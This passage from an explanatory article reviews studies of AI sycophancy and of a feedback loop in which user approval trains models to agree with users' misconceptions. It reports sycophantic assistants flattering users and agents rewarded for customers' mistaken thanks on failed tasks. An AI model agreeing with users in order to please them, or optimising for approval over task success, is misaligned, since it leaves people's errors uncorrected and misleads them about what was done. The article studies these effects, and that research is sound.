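Their own results were weaker. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and neither this share nor the average change in confidence differed significantly between the four versions. Confidence fell more often with the accurate version (13.9% of discussions) than with the default (3.6%), but the overall test for differences in how often it fell just missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In a second study, with 198 people, the four versions made no detectable difference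 to the quality of emails that people revised with their help.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a control group with no assistant. Those with an assistant talked to it about personal matters every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant consistently felt more understood and rated the conversations as more helpful. However, they were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral assistant, and about as intellectually humble. They were more certain than people with the challenging assistant.

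This pattern resembles the one in the debugging study, where agreement did harm mainly by leaving mistakes uncorrected. But the three-week study concerned personal dilemmas, which usually have no agreed correct answer, so we can't tell from it whether false beliefs became more common. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people who had just talked to a sycophantic assistant felt less need to discuss the matter with a friend or relative, who might have corrected a mistake that the assistant let stand.

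### How a feedback loop could form

Together, these effects could form a loop. A mistaken user approves of an answer that agrees with them, and developers train the model on that approval. The model then agrees more often, so more users keep or acquire the mistake, and their ratings favour agreement even more.

We can illustrate how this might work with the numbers from the section on sycophancy. People who hold a misconception prefer an agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers one 40% of the time. The base model agrees 30% of the time, and β, the strength of training, is 10.

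| Share of raters with the misconception | Comparisons won by agreement | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 16% |
| 30% | 52% | 49% |
| 40% | 56% | 83% |

Suppose 30% of raters hold the misconception at first, and the model trained on their ratings agrees with it about half the time. If talking to the model raises the share of raters who hold the misconception to 40%, the next model, trained from the same base on the new ratings, will agree with it 83% of the time. If talking to the first model instead lowers that share to 20%, the next model will agree 16% of the time. The same process can reduce mistakes or spread them, depending on how people's beliefs respond to the model, and the evidence on that is more mixed than for any other part of the loop.

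Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse such a loop mathematically. In their model, people make noisy observations of some quantity and report their beliefs to an AI system. The AI combines these reports and sends the result back. People treat it as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence again. The group almost surely fails to settle on the truth if

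(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives the AI's. The product on the left is the factor by which the total weight of old opinions grows each time they pass from people to the AI and back. Above 1, old opinions multiply faster than new observations can correct them. With 100 people, the loop crosses this threshold if both weights are above 0.1.

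That may be harder to reach than it sounds, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. Its AI learns people's beliefs directly, whereas an AI trained with RLHF learns which answers they prefer.

### Which parts of the loop have researchers tested?

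Earlier experiments support some of the links separately. The Elfie study showed that beliefs can change feedback, and the work on sycophancy showed that training can amplify a preference for agreement. The GPT-4o episode may have involved both that preference and its amplification, but OpenAI didn't report whether users' beliefs changed.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models serve simulated customers by day and train each night on conversations that seemed to have pleased the customers. In one experiment, the models changed bookings and orders in a database that the customers couldn't see. A separate model judged whether each customer's last reaction was positive. It was generally right, but 80% of the conversations it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. One customer, for instance, asked to cancel all their flights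 and said "C'est parfait" although the agent had not completed the task.

Over 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4%. Bad feedback wasn't the only cause, because versions trained only on real successes also fell, to 13%, and the difference between the two training methods wasn't significant with three runs of each. The contrast was clearest on airline tasks, where the versions trained on real successes ended at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions at 2%. The smaller model selected few conversations to learn from and did not collapse in this way.

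In these experiments, a model that gets worse has more failures to learn from, which is itself a feedback loop. But the simulated customers didn't learn anything, and they mistakenly thanked the agent for the same reason from the first day to the last.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines a political version of the loop. People with different politics choose different chatbots, each chatbot learns from its own users, and the growing differences affect which chatbot people choose next. The researchers drew on an earlier experiment in which political identity predicted people's choice of model. They then trained copies of the same models on simulated feedback from audiences that were 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. The paired copies gave different answers to 12–41% of new survey questions on which the parties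 disagree strongly.

The researchers tested the two halves together only in a computer simulation, where the models did attract different audiences and become more different from each other. Their remedy was to pool feedback from both groups. In a small model, full pooling reduced the share of differing answers from 31.9% to 3.8%. Pooling works because the two groups' preferences differ, so it wouldn't correct a misconception that most people in both groups share.

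Qiu and colleagues simulated how beliefs change when people repeatedly consult an authority that summarises their own group's views. The same language model played the authority and all 100 people. On all four topics, the group converged on a position near one extreme. The topics were matters of opinion, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Language models may also change their minds more easily than people do.

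They also looked for signs of a loop in a year of real conversations with ChatGPT models. The range of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages tended to narrow after the service switched to a new version of the model. But with GPT-3.5 the range widened over the whole period, and when the researchers followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed significant narrowing. A narrower range of ideas also doesn't mean that more of them are false.

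| Study | Source of the reactions | Did a model train on them? | Could the observers' beliefs change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | 24 students | No | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | 1,364 people | No | Yes |
| Kongsilp | Simulated customers | Yes, every night | No |
| Törnberg and colleagues | Simulated users based on survey answers | Yes | No, only their choice of model |
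| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | 100 simulated people | No, the authority read their beliefs | Yes |

None of these studies followed real people through the whole loop, and Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials. They suggest that AI companies could run them on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension to change the answers people see. To test the whole loop, researchers would also have to retrain the chatbot on participants' ratings, give it back to the same people, and check whether both their beliefs and their next ratings had become less accurate.
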